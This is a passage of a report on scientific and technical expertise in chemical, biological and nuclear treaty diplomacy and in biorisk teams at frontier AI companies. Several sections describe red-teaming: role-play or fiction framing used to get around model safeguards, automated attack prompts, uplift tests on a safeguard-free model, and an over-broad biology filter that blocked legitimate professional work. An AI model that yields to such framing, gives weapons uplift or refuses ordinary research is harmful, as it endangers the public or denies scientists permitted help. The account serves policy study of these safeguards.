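Unlike Britain, Kenya sent more people to Geneva than to The Hague. It sent 11 to Geneva and two to The Hague, both from its mission there. Uganda sent ten to Geneva and three to The Hague. The lists don't include reasons, but interest in disease, the timing of a budget or a donor willing to pay for flights could each explain the difference. The two countries show that a delegation's size depends on a government's choices about a particular meeting as well as on what it can afford.

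#### People who attend both

About 20 people from 16 countries appear on both lists. They include both deputy heads of Britain's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a third secretary from China's arms control department, a Canadian programme manager for biological and chemical security, and a Hungarian official whose job title includes both conventions. Nearly all of them work in their national capitals.

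This is a small number compared with 479 and about 720, but these may be some of the most useful people in either meeting. The ambassadors in Geneva and The Hague hold separate posts and will move on separately, but an official who travels to both cities can remember how countries solved a problem under one treaty when they are just beginning to discuss it under the other. Some overlap is expected, because many governments put chemical and biological weapons in the same office. The United States also has such an office, but it sent different people to the two meetings.

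#### Limits of the comparison

Delegates discussed proposals at the BWC session, which lasted two weeks in August, whereas the CWC conference lasted five days and took decisions on money and staff. The CWC conference also attracted more senior politicians, including Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who headed a delegation of 13, and a Ukrainian deputy foreign minister. A BWC review conference would be a closer match to the CWC conference and might draw more people than a working group does.

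Small states' attendance in The Hague may also look better than it is. About 32 heads of delegation worked in Brussels, most as ambassadors or embassy staff, and five more came from London. Someone who also handles relations with Belgium and the European Union may spend only a few days a year on chemical weapons. A train from Brussels costs much less than a flight to Geneva, so some delegates are on the OPCW's list only because they already worked nearby.

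### What is known about the 2026 nuclear conference

The NPT comparison is much weaker. The United Nations names a list of participants among the documents of the 2026 review conference, but there is no count by employer to compare with the two above. The text below therefore describes only a few senior people, without giving the share of scientists.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states attended the conference, which met in New York for four weeks and could not agree on an eight-page draft. The parties had planned to divide the agenda among several main committees, under a decision reprinted in a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), so small delegations probably had trouble keeping up.

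The conference's president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, is a generalist. His UNODA biography lists a first degree in international relations and a master's in law. He has negotiated on sustainable development, helped to run Viet Nam's term on the UN Security Council and overseen relations with South-East Asia. He also has some background in disarmament, having taken part in the UN disarmament fellowship in 2005, worked on Viet Nam's preparations to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty and overseen Viet Nam's term on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Twenty-one years passed between the fellowship and the presidency, so a count of what fellows do in the year after their training would have missed him.

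Russia's delegation also had a foreign ministry official as its head, ambassador-at-large Andrei Belousov, whom the newspaper Kommersant interviewed after the conference (Elena Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*). The US statement came from an assistant secretary of state, Yeaw (2026), who told delegates in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* that the room held "some of the world's foremost experts on these issues". That may have been more than politeness, but a few names at the top of delegations can't show whether it was, because ambassadors and assistant secretaries usually speak first regardless of who else is in the delegation.

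The participant list of the NPT's 2019 preparatory committee hints at who the technical people might be. Algeria's delegation included its atomic energy commissioner and a director from the national nuclear energy commission, much as Algeria sent people from the domestic bodies most affected by the other two treaties. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, so an atomic energy agency can benefit from the meeting as well as explain its own work there. But a preparatory committee is a less important meeting than a review conference, and one delegation from seven years earlier is too little evidence to generalize to 130 delegations.

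### Delegation size and national wealth

Money affects whether a country comes at all more than it affects how many people it sends, as a rough comparison of members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, with everyone else suggests. In August 2025, 35 of the 37 OECD members that belong to the BWC attended (95 per cent), compared with 87 of the other 152 parties (57 per cent). The OECD members that attended sent an average of 5.1 people, and the other countries that attended sent 3.5.

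The gap was similar in The Hague, though more countries outside the OECD attended. All 37 OECD members of the CWC attended and sent an average of 6.5 delegates. Of the other 156 members, 121 (78 per cent) attended and sent an average of 4.0.

OECD membership is a crude measure of wealth, since the OECD includes Colombia and Mexico but not Singapore or the Gulf states. Income also doesn't predict the size of many individual delegations. Singapore and Estonia are rich but sent one person each to the BWC session, while Zimbabwe sent six, five of them from its defence ministry. Being a major military power also seems to matter, since the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed each had at least ten delegates in Geneva.

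The effect of delegation size on a negotiation is hard to measure, but sending nobody is probably worse than sending a small team. A lone third secretary can object to a paragraph before the meeting adopts it by consensus, while a country with nobody in the room has to trust a neighbour or a regional group to object for it. Nearly all the richer members attend, so the missing governments are overwhelmingly those with the fewest laboratories and the least public health capacity. The BWC's promises of scientific cooperation were partly intended for these countries.

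### Women and men in the delegations

Women made up 33 per cent of the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2017, according to Dalaqua, Egeland and Hugo. Judging by the titles before people's names in the two 2025 lists, women made up about 41 per cent of state delegates at the BWC session and about 35 per cent at the CWC conference.

These figures are approximate. The BWC list contains errors, such as a masculine title next to a feminine job description, and the obvious ones were corrected for this count. A few people are listed with only "Dr" or a military rank, so their gender had to be judged. These cases could change the BWC figure by perhaps one percentage point.

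These figures do not show that the share rose from 33 to 41 per cent, because the 2017 figure covers another body, in New York, with a wider agenda and different delegations. The two 2025 meetings also differ by six points within three months, which clearly has nothing to do with progress over time. Part of that difference may come from who the extra delegates were. Brazil's eight defence delegates in The Hague were all men, for example, and so were 14 of Russia's 19 delegates.

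Women were less common among heads of delegation. The person named first, who is usually the head, was a woman in about 32 per cent of BWC delegations and 26 per cent of those in The Hague. Both figures are about nine points below women's share of all delegates. Some of the gap may close as today's counsellors become ambassadors, but only if ministries promote women at the same rate as men and keep giving them weapons posts.

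Differences between countries are larger than either gap. All five Australians at the BWC session were women, as were eight of the nine South Africans. Ireland, Libya and Pakistan each sent five men and no women. About a quarter of all delegations had no women, but many of those had only one or two members, so the absence of women may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation at the CWC conference, where all eight of Pakistan's delegates and all seven of Morocco's were men.

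## How scientific and military advice reaches the diplomats

Few delegations can bring an expert on every subject, so diplomats at weapons talks also rely on other ministries, laboratories at home and the staff of treaty organisations. Under the CWC they have a permanent board of scientists as well. The BWC offers them the least help of the three treaties.

### Advisers inside a delegation

A military adviser tells the diplomats what a proposed commitment would mean for the armed forces. The adviser does much of this work before a session, while ministries are agreeing on the delegation's instructions. Suppose several countries propose that every state declare its laboratories for biological defence. The adviser works out which sites the state would have to declare and whether the details would reveal a weakness, such as a disease for which the army has no vaccine. A laboratory scientist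 is more likely to worry that the proposal's definition of these laboratories might leave out the ones that matter and include hundreds of hospitals.

During the session, advisers read new amendments and tell the diplomats whether a changed word matters. They often have to answer quickly, since delegates may settle a paragraph over lunch, leaving little time to email a laboratory several time zones away. Advisers also talk to their counterparts in other delegations, and one officer may learn from another why a country objects to a sentence. Afterwards they report to their own ministry or institute on what the proposals would require. Some also help complete the yearly declarations that BWC members have agreed to exchange about high-security laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks, because a foreign ministry can't complete these alone.

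An adviser who thinks the delegation's instructions are technically wrong cannot change them, but the head of delegation can ask the capital for new ones. The ministries there have to agree on an answer, and if they cannot, the question goes to ministers. Until an answer comes, the diplomat follows the existing instructions or tells the meeting that the government has not yet taken a position. A defence official usually has more influence than a university scientist, because the defence ministry probably helped to approve the instructions and can object to changing them, while the scientist can only try to persuade. Governments rarely publish their instructions or the advice behind them, so it is hard to tell how often advisers succeed.

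Laboratory findings sometimes reach diplomats through ministers instead. In February 2026 the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, citing analyses of samples from his remains, announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The five governments sent their statement to the OPCW, which passed it to all member states along with Russia's notes. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the OPCW's head explained that using any toxic chemical to kill breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic. He left the next step to the member states.

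### The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board

The CWC provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The Director-General appoints its 25 members from candidates nominated by member states. Members serve for three years and can serve a second term. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* lists the board's documents from its first session in 1998 to the present, including repeated calls for nominations. Five new members joined in January 2024, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024).

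Governments nominate candidates for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but its members are not supposed to speak for their governments. A scientist in a delegation, by contrast, has to support the national line in public. Soldiers can also serve on the board, and the chair in May 2024, Günter Povoden, was a colonel at the Austrian army's centre for defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By April 2025 the chair was Imee Su Martinez, a professor at the University of the Philippines, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025).

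The board reports to the Director-General, who advises the member states. Its April 2025 session followed the usual route. The scientists met from 1 to 4 April and wrote a report. The Director-General commented on it in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), a note of 10 June to the Executive Council. The council consists of 41 member states and oversees the organisation between yearly conferences. It met in July, so its diplomats could discuss the advice about three months after the scientists had finished.

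Acting on advice can take much longer. In 2018 the board recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI and related fields. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022 and called for close monitoring again in 2023. The Director-General announced a dedicated working group in July 2024, and the group's report came out in March 2026, eight years after the 2018 recommendation.

Some questions stay open because governments disagree about the answer. The board published a report on the convergence of chemistry and biology in 2014. In April 2025, Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, said that member states still differed, for example, on how to treat chemicals made by biological processes when deciding which factories to declare. She also said they had not agreed on how to define risk when choosing sites to inspect, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting*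 (2025). More advice on chemistry would help little here, because a wider definition would mean more declarations and inspections for some countries' industries.

### The seven-year limit on OPCW staff

OPCW staff, who include many chemists and engineers, also advise delegations. With few exceptions, professional staff may serve no more than seven years in total. The limit applies even to senior posts. The OPCW's vacancy notice *Legal Adviser (Director) (D-2) (Re-opened)* repeats the seven-year maximum and offers a three-year contract with six months' probation.

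Supporters argue that such limits open posts to people from more countries and bring in staff who have recently worked in a laboratory or chemical plant. The limits also prevent a small group from holding the inspectorate's jobs for decades, which matters because the organisation's members have to trust its inspectors. The drawback is that staff leave just when they know the work best.

The director of the OPCW's Inspectorate and an inspection team leader told the AI working group in April 2025 that the rotation policy brings in new inspectors every year, so training and mentoring are essential for keeping knowledge in the organisation. They acknowledged that rotation also makes it harder to keep inspections consistent. Their account is credible because they work with the problem daily, but the summary of their talk gives no figures for errors or lost time. Training takes up a lot of time.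 Between the council sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW ran 30 courses for staff who inspect industry, and 53 inspectors attended at least one. Some of this training would be necessary even without rotation, because equipment changes.

Member states have looked for ways to soften the rule without abolishing it. In exceptional circumstances, a decision text from OPCW (2023) would let the Director-General extend contracts a year at a time, for up to three years beyond the seven-year limit. In March 2025 the Executive Council took a decision on rehiring former staff in exceptional cases (OPCW, 2025). Japan supported the change as a balance between keeping valuable expertise and remaining a non-career organisation.

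Seven years is still long by diplomatic standards. An OPCW inspector may well outlast the ambassador who receives the inspection reports, and perhaps that ambassador's successor. Member states that want to retain knowledge for longer have to do so in their own ministries and laboratories.

### The OPCW working group on AI

The Director-General set up the Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence for one year, from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its mandate was to explain how AI affects the purpose of the CWC and to identify risks and opportunities for carrying the treaty out. It had to cover six technical areas:

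- planning how to make a chemical, including working backwards from the finished molecule
- automated and remote-controlled production
- the quality and protection of data
- predicting the properties of chemicals
- combining data from several sensors
- simulation and training

The mandate also asked what warning signs might reveal misuse of AI, and which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use.

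#### Members and speakers

The group had 15 members. Its chair was Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture, who also sat on the Scientific Advisory Board. Her deputy was Hajar Mousannif, an AI researcher at Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco. The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists all members and outside speakers and their employers, so they can be counted by employer.

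| Employer | Members | Outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | 6 |
| Frontier AI company (Google DeepMind) | 1 | 1 |
| Company specialising in AI for chemistry | 1 | 2 |
| Other company | 1 | 3 |
| Armed forces or military academy | 2 | 0 |
| Other research, non-profit or international body | 2 | 2 |
| AI safety institute | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

Only two of these 29 people came from a frontier AI company, Google DeepMind. A broader definition of "AI company" would add a member and a speaker from Chemical.AI and one speaker each from molecule.one, IBM and NVIDIA, for a total of seven. Nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or an AI safety institute.

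The members were mostly chemists who use AI and computer scientists who work on chemistry, and none was listed as a diplomat. One member builds laboratories that plan and run their own experiments, another identifies unknown substances from their chemical signatures, and a third manages data for a division of the American Chemical Society. Their expertise suited the mandate, which was mainly about chemistry, but it left the group with little first-hand knowledge of how companies test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities.

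Most of what the group heard on that subject came from Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind, who spoke at the April meeting. She described how the company works out what an attacker might do, tests models against limits it has set, and then adds safeguards such as filtering training data and monitoring for malicious use. Members asked about people who get around safeguards by framing dangerous requests as role play or fiction. She and others replied that newer models resisted this better but gaps remained.

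#### From The Hague to Shanghai

After an online introduction in January, the group met in person in The Hague in April, in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June, and at the OPCW's technology centre in September. The Shanghai venue was an AI centre that China runs for cooperation with the other BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), a member from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped to host the meeting, opened it with a survey of Chinese AI. The European Union and the United States paid for much of the group's work. It is unusual for a group discussing AI and weapons to meet in China with European and American funding, and this was probably easier because a treaty organisation convened the group.

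Members also met online every two weeks from March to November, and some gathered in December to write the report. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to combine their contributions into draft text that they could check.

#### What the group concluded

The members found that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, but they did not think it had removed the need for chemists. In June the subgroup on synthesis reported that freely available planning tools usually lead to routes already in the scientific literature, and that judging a new route still takes deep expertise. In September members concluded that automated laboratories were still largely confined to research, and that cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up limited the immediate risk (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). These judgements describe the tools of 2025, and the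 final report appeared eleven months after Iljazi told the members that meaningful advances were arriving within weeks. The group concluded that no single assessment could stay sufficient for long.

It made 16 recommendations. On misuse, it proposed that the OPCW keep a list of companies selling AI tools for chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that do not check who their users are. It also recommended partnerships with AI developers, many of whom may know little about the CWC, and a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse.

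Half of the recommendations deal with the OPCW's own use of AI. The group proposed a system to digitise and organise the declarations that countries submit, with experts checking the results, and a secure chatbot for staff that would run without an outside connection. It also recommended simulations for training inspectors, better tools for identifying chemicals, and hiring data scientists and software engineers. For member states, it suggested pairing countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still acquiring them.

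In April and June, one subgroup discussed a permanent AI unit within the Scientific Advisory Board, but the final recommendations do not include one. They instead let the OPCW choose between periodic assessments by staff, expert meetings and smaller groups of board members. The same subgroup had wanted some of the work to fit with that of AI safety institutes, but the 16 recommendations do not mention the institutes.

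#### What happened to the advice

The OPCW put the report online in early March 2026. On 10 March the Director-General told the Executive Council that the board still had to adopt it formally and that he would then have to endorse it. The board's next session was scheduled for May. Nikolaus Korczynski, Germany's deputy representative, welcomed the report the day after the Director-General spoke, before the board had adopted it, and called the recommendations "well-balanced" (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). At the same session, Britain welcomed the board's work on emerging technologies (UK government, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

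Korczynski also welcomed new posts for an AI adviser and an adviser on biochemistry. Diplomats can consult them between board meetings, but the group had recommended a technical team, not a single AI adviser. How much more the OPCW does may depend on its budget. Late payments by member states forced it to take 3 million euros from its reserves in 2025. Its inspectors had already told the working group that tight budgets and confidentiality rules limited their use of AI and drones.

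### The BWC's missing science body

The BWC has no counterpart to the Scientific Advisory Board. States parties can bring their own scientists, and outside experts can give talks alongside the formal sessions, but no one is permanently responsible for reviewing new research and advising all 189 states parties on it. A diplomat who asks an ally, a UN official and a think tank whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build may get three different answers.

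In 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to try out a possible format for scientific review for the BWC, using AI as the topic. They reflected the treaty's wide membership better than the OPCW's group, whose 15 members had employers in 12 countries. The trial demonstrated that such a mix of experts could be assembled for a difficult topic, but it could not test whether governments would accept findings they disliked, because the experts' conclusions were not binding.

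Delegations have argued for years over who should sit on a permanent body. If every state party can send an expert, no country is left out, but the meetings may come to resemble the diplomatic sessions they are supposed to inform. A small group can write a report faster, but countries without a seat may distrust the report, especially if most members come from rich countries with large biotechnology industries.

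Copying the OPCW would not be simple either. Its board advises a Director-General, who can decide which advice to take up and how to present it to governments, and a member of the OPCW's staff serves as the board's secretary. The BWC has no director-general and only a very small support unit. Its scientists would probably have to report more directly to the states parties, which would bring politics in sooner, and someone would have to pay for staff to organise their work.

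Despite the progress in August 2026, the science mechanism was still only a proposal when the BWC working group's tenth session opened on 7 December. Broad support for it may not be enough, because the group needs consensus on its whole report. A government that objects to the text on verification, for example, can hold up the science mechanism as well.

### Technical advice in nuclear diplomacy

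The NPT has no scientific board, but its members can draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2025, Paul Schneeweiss of the agency told the OPCW's working group how the agency's safeguards department, which runs the inspections, uses AI. Staff use it every day to translate, sort and rank public information. Other tools help them digitise paper reports, and they are developing prototypes to find new buildings in satellite images and flag important moments in surveillance recordings. They also have a secure chatbot, much like the one the working group later recommended.

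The department's data scientists proposed many of these projects to their managers. In January 2025 more than 300 of its staff and 30 outside experts attended a workshop on AI in nuclear verification. Neither the BWC nor the OPCW has anything on this scale. But Schneeweiss was modest about the results and saw AI as a way to do easy tasks faster, with human experts remaining responsible for every decision.

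This expertise reaches diplomats mainly in Vienna, where the International Atomic Energy Agency reports to a board of governments. NPT review conferences take place elsewhere and cover more than inspections, so delegations may also bring specialists from home. Someone like Algeria's atomic energy commissioner can explain reactors, fuel and inspections to the diplomats.

Independent advice on disarmament is harder to get. The agency's routine inspections do not cover warheads, and the people who know most about building and dismantling them work under strict secrecy for the governments that own them. When one of those governments tells a review conference that a proposal for verifying warhead destruction would not work, most other delegations have no one who can test the claim.

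## Who does biorisk work at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies employ the kinds of technical specialists that most treaty delegations lack, and employ them year-round. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have staff who test models for dangerous biological knowledge, build filters, look for misuse, set risk thresholds and talk to governments. Many people do more than one of these jobs. For example, a virologist who designs a test may also present the results to the executives who decide whether to release the model.

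### People who test models

Google DeepMind's virologists work in its Responsible Development and Innovation team. *Senior Virologist, DeepMind*, a job advertisement from July 2026, describes a scientist with long laboratory experience who develops biology tests for AI models and reports the results to decision-makers. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team, part of the Safety Systems department, does this work, according to the advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. Another advertisement for the same team, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, describes a researcher who chooses the test data, writes the marking schemes and maintains older tests so that they do not stop working unnoticed.

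Anthropic seems to have moved some of its biological testing from its Frontier Red Team to its Safeguards organisation. In 2025 it advertised for a biologist to join the Frontier Red Team, under the title *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*. (Red teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A 2026 Anthropic advertisement places this team in the Policy organisation and gives its focus for the year as highly autonomous AI systems, although the team's blog still covers biosecurity. By July 2026 the company was advertising for biologists to run tests in Safeguards and help build the filters (Anthropic, 2026), so the same people would see what a model can do and how well the company can block it.

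Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, explains how some of these tests work. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with a version whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, and scored its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant it gave rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, adding or dropping one can change the result, so choosing the panel is an important part of a tester's job.

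Written tests are becoming less useful because models have overtaken the experts. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts averaged 0.22. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on knowledge tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. A company can no longer use such tests to measure how much more dangerous its next model is. Testers now also use long, multi-step tasks, which are harder to mark and often need a specialist to judge whether a plausible plan would work.

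### People who build filters and look for misuse

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff revised a filter that blocked almost all biology questions when Claude Fable 5 launched. Smaller AI systems, known as classifiers, spotted these questions and sent them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then made new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's testing, the new version reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. It still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and molecular design.

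This work needs biologists to tell which requests belong to ordinary research and, at a different stage, engineers to tell whether the classifier has learned the rule or only a few suspicious words. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* describes a team with both skills, whose manager decides when a safeguard is ready to use. A Google DeepMind advertisement for an engineer places the Frontier Safety Mitigation team inside the Gemini Safety team, so the company's filter builders and virologists appear to work in different teams.

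Looking for misuse is closer to police or intelligence work. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (the E is for explosives) is for someone who can search large sets of user data, trace patterns of behaviour and write intelligence reports. Investigators may have to handle urgent cases at weekends. Their manager, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026), personally leads cases that require scientific judgement to tell curiosity or legitimate research from an attempt to build a weapon. A mistake could cut off a legitimate scientist or help an attacker.

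OpenAI's equivalent is its Intelligence and Investigations team. The team employs a red-teaming expert to run the company's "bio bounty", which rewards outside researchers for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, this person invites experts to take part, updates the challenge questions and does the final review of biological risk before OpenAI pays an award.

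OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests in which other AI models wrote prompts meant to get around the new model's training, including prompts about biology. Automating these attacks lets a company try far more of them than its staff could write. It probably also gives the company's biologists more time for the harder task of judging whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory.

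### People who set thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

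In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it said it could not be fully confident either way. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would notice. To judge this well, Anthropic needs advice from people who know what the world's best specialists can do, but there are few such people, and the higher threshold depends on their scarcity.

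OpenAI's Preparedness team maintains the company's framework for severe risks, and its researchers advise on which test results should count as crossing a threshold. At Anthropic, the biological safety manager turns results into recommendations, which company leaders act on. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires the company to identify the ability level at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. It provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

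Companies can revise their thresholds much faster than states can revise a treaty. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued new versions in February and September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when models improve every few months, but it also lets a company loosen a commitment without outside consent.

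### Staff who deal with governments

Job titles can mislead a diplomat looking for the right person to talk to. A policy officer in a foreign ministry usually works on what the government wants from other countries, but "policy" at an AI company often means the rules for what a model may answer. The person hired through Anthropic's job listing *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) would design tests, review suspicious use and help engineers improve detection. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is a technical research group, although it is part of the company's Policy organisation.

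Some of the people who talk to governments are investigators or scientists. Anthropic's threat intelligence manager regularly briefs officials on how people might misuse AI. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, Google DeepMind advertised in July 2026 for a lead "threat modeler" in London to work out how an attacker might use a model, with duties that include contact with governments. Google DeepMind's *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind* describes a virologist who explains technical risks to executives and policy leaders. Anthropic also has government affairs staff, who work with its biological safety manager.

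This arrangement lets officials question someone who knows the tests well. But an investigator who can explain AI misuse clearly to one government may have no experience of how 189 states negotiate a text, and might not know which findings a delegation could use.

### What the job advertisements ask for

Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were both advertising for chemical weapons experts. Anthropic had posted its advertisement about a week earlier. The same job appeared at the same salary on a job board for government-relations professionals in late April, so Anthropic may have had trouble filling it.

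Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent harmful uses of AI. The jobs it described dealt with scams, cybercrime, explosives and nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how many of the 32 involve biology. Anthropic told Axios that it names the harm in each job title to attract the right candidates, and that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety.

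The table below compares eight of the jobs. Pay is the advertised annual salary in US dollars, before any bonus or shares.

| Company | Job | Training and experience sought | Clearance or nationality | Location | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research manager, biological safety | Knowledge of modern biology, Python and team management; 8 years in life sciences preferred | None stated | San Francisco | 405,000–485,000 |
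| Anthropic | Biological safety research scientist | Life-science PhD or equivalent experience; programming | None stated | San Francisco or New York | 300,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic | Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Chemistry PhD; 5 to 8 or more years in weapons defence | None stated | San Francisco or Washington | 245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence manager | Weapons expertise and team leadership; advanced science degree preferred | Top Secret clearance preferred | San Francisco, New York or Washington | 375,000–455,000 |
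| Google DeepMind | Principal virologist | Virology PhD or equivalent; 15 years with dangerous pathogens in a security setting | None stated | Six US locations | 307,000–427,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Senior virologist | Virology PhD or equivalent; 2 years of postdoctoral or clinical work and 2 years in biosecurity and AI | None stated | Mountain View or New York | 174,000–253,000 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | Scientific background; at least 8 years of technical CBRN work | None stated | San Francisco, Seattle or remote in the US | 158,400–320,000 |
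| OpenAI | Researcher, biological and chemical risks | Machine-learning engineering or a similar technical field; no biology degree | US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum | San Francisco | 310,000–460,000 |

The ninth job is a threat investigator at Anthropic, with a salary of 230,000 to 290,000 dollars. Four of the nine jobs are mainly for biologists, four are for people with experience in weapons defence or security work, and one is for a machine-learning researcher. These categories overlap, since the principal virologist also needs a security background. None of the companies asks for experience in negotiation or in a foreign ministry.

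These nine advertisements are not a random sample or a complete list. Companies advertise the jobs they have trouble filling and may fill others through people they already know. Some companies accept "equivalent experience" instead of a doctorate, so fewer of their scientists may have doctorates than the table suggests.

Pay seems to depend more on machine-learning skill than on knowledge of weapons. OpenAI's salary for the researcher, who needs no biology degree, starts at $310,000. That is almost the maximum for its red-teaming specialist, who needs at least eight years of CBRN work. At Anthropic, the biologist who can program starts at $300,000, more than the chemical weapons expert's maximum. Differences in seniority may explain some of this, and the figures leave out shares, which can be worth a lot.

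Pay for biologists may also be rising. Anthropic advertised a job for a biologist on its Frontier Red Team at $315,000 to $340,000 in 2025, and a similar job in Safeguards a year later at up to $405,000. Axios concluded that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government". A few advertisements can't prove such a shift, but a health ministry would have trouble matching these salaries to keep a virologist who can program.

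#### Security clearance and nationality

None of the nine jobs requires a security clearance, though Anthropic prefers an active Top Secret clearance for its threat intelligence manager and counts one as an advantage for its investigator. People with this clearance have usually worked for the US government or its contractors, and they can read classified assessments of weapons programmes if the government chooses to share them. Most foreign scientists could not get one.

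OpenAI restricts its researcher job to certain US residents because the work may involve technology under export controls. Anthropic says it sponsors visas, so foreign biologists can apply for many of its jobs, but they would have to move because all nine jobs are in the United States. Google DeepMind has a post in London, but the people who measure this danger are still far more geographically concentrated than the delegates who discuss it, who came from 122 states in August 2025.

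#### Knowledge of the treaties

Several companies want their scientists to know about the weapons treaties. Anthropic requires its biological safety manager and its research scientist to be familiar with biosecurity rules, and gives the BWC as an example. Google DeepMind prefers candidates for its senior virologist job who know the convention. For its chemical weapons job, Anthropic counts experience at the OPCW or the International Atomic Energy Agency as an advantage.

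Newly posted diplomats get less preparation in the other group's field, judging by the syllabus of the UN's orientation course. But familiarity with a treaty is a modest requirement. An applicant could meet it by reading the text and a few summaries, without ever watching states argue about compliance.

### Outside testers and contractors

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, but several outside organisations contributed to the biological ones:

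- SecureBio worked on three of the automated tests, including a virology test made with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.
- Deloitte, a consulting firm, and Signature Science, a scientific contractor, helped to develop long virology tasks.
- Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, partnered on two tests of predicting or designing biological sequences.
- Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists.

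Outside partners can supply people an AI company would struggle to gather on its own. Since 2018, Dyno had given one of its tasks to 57 people skilled in both machine learning and biology, so Anthropic could compare the model with an existing group of experts.

The Frontier Design Group exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. The best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

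If this result holds up, companies may need fewer narrow specialists for some work, and the only scientist in a small delegation might cover more subjects with an AI model's help. But five teams are too few to settle the question, and the "generalists" were all trained biologists. The specialists also noticed that two parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had missed. In its other tests, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their work. A diplomat without scientific training would be more likely to do the same.

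Anthropic also used its own "STEM Fellows" (scientists, engineers and mathematicians) as red teamers for the first time. They tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, following instructions similar to those for the outside experts. Their plans had large gaps, and reviewers rated them marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to get useful answers.

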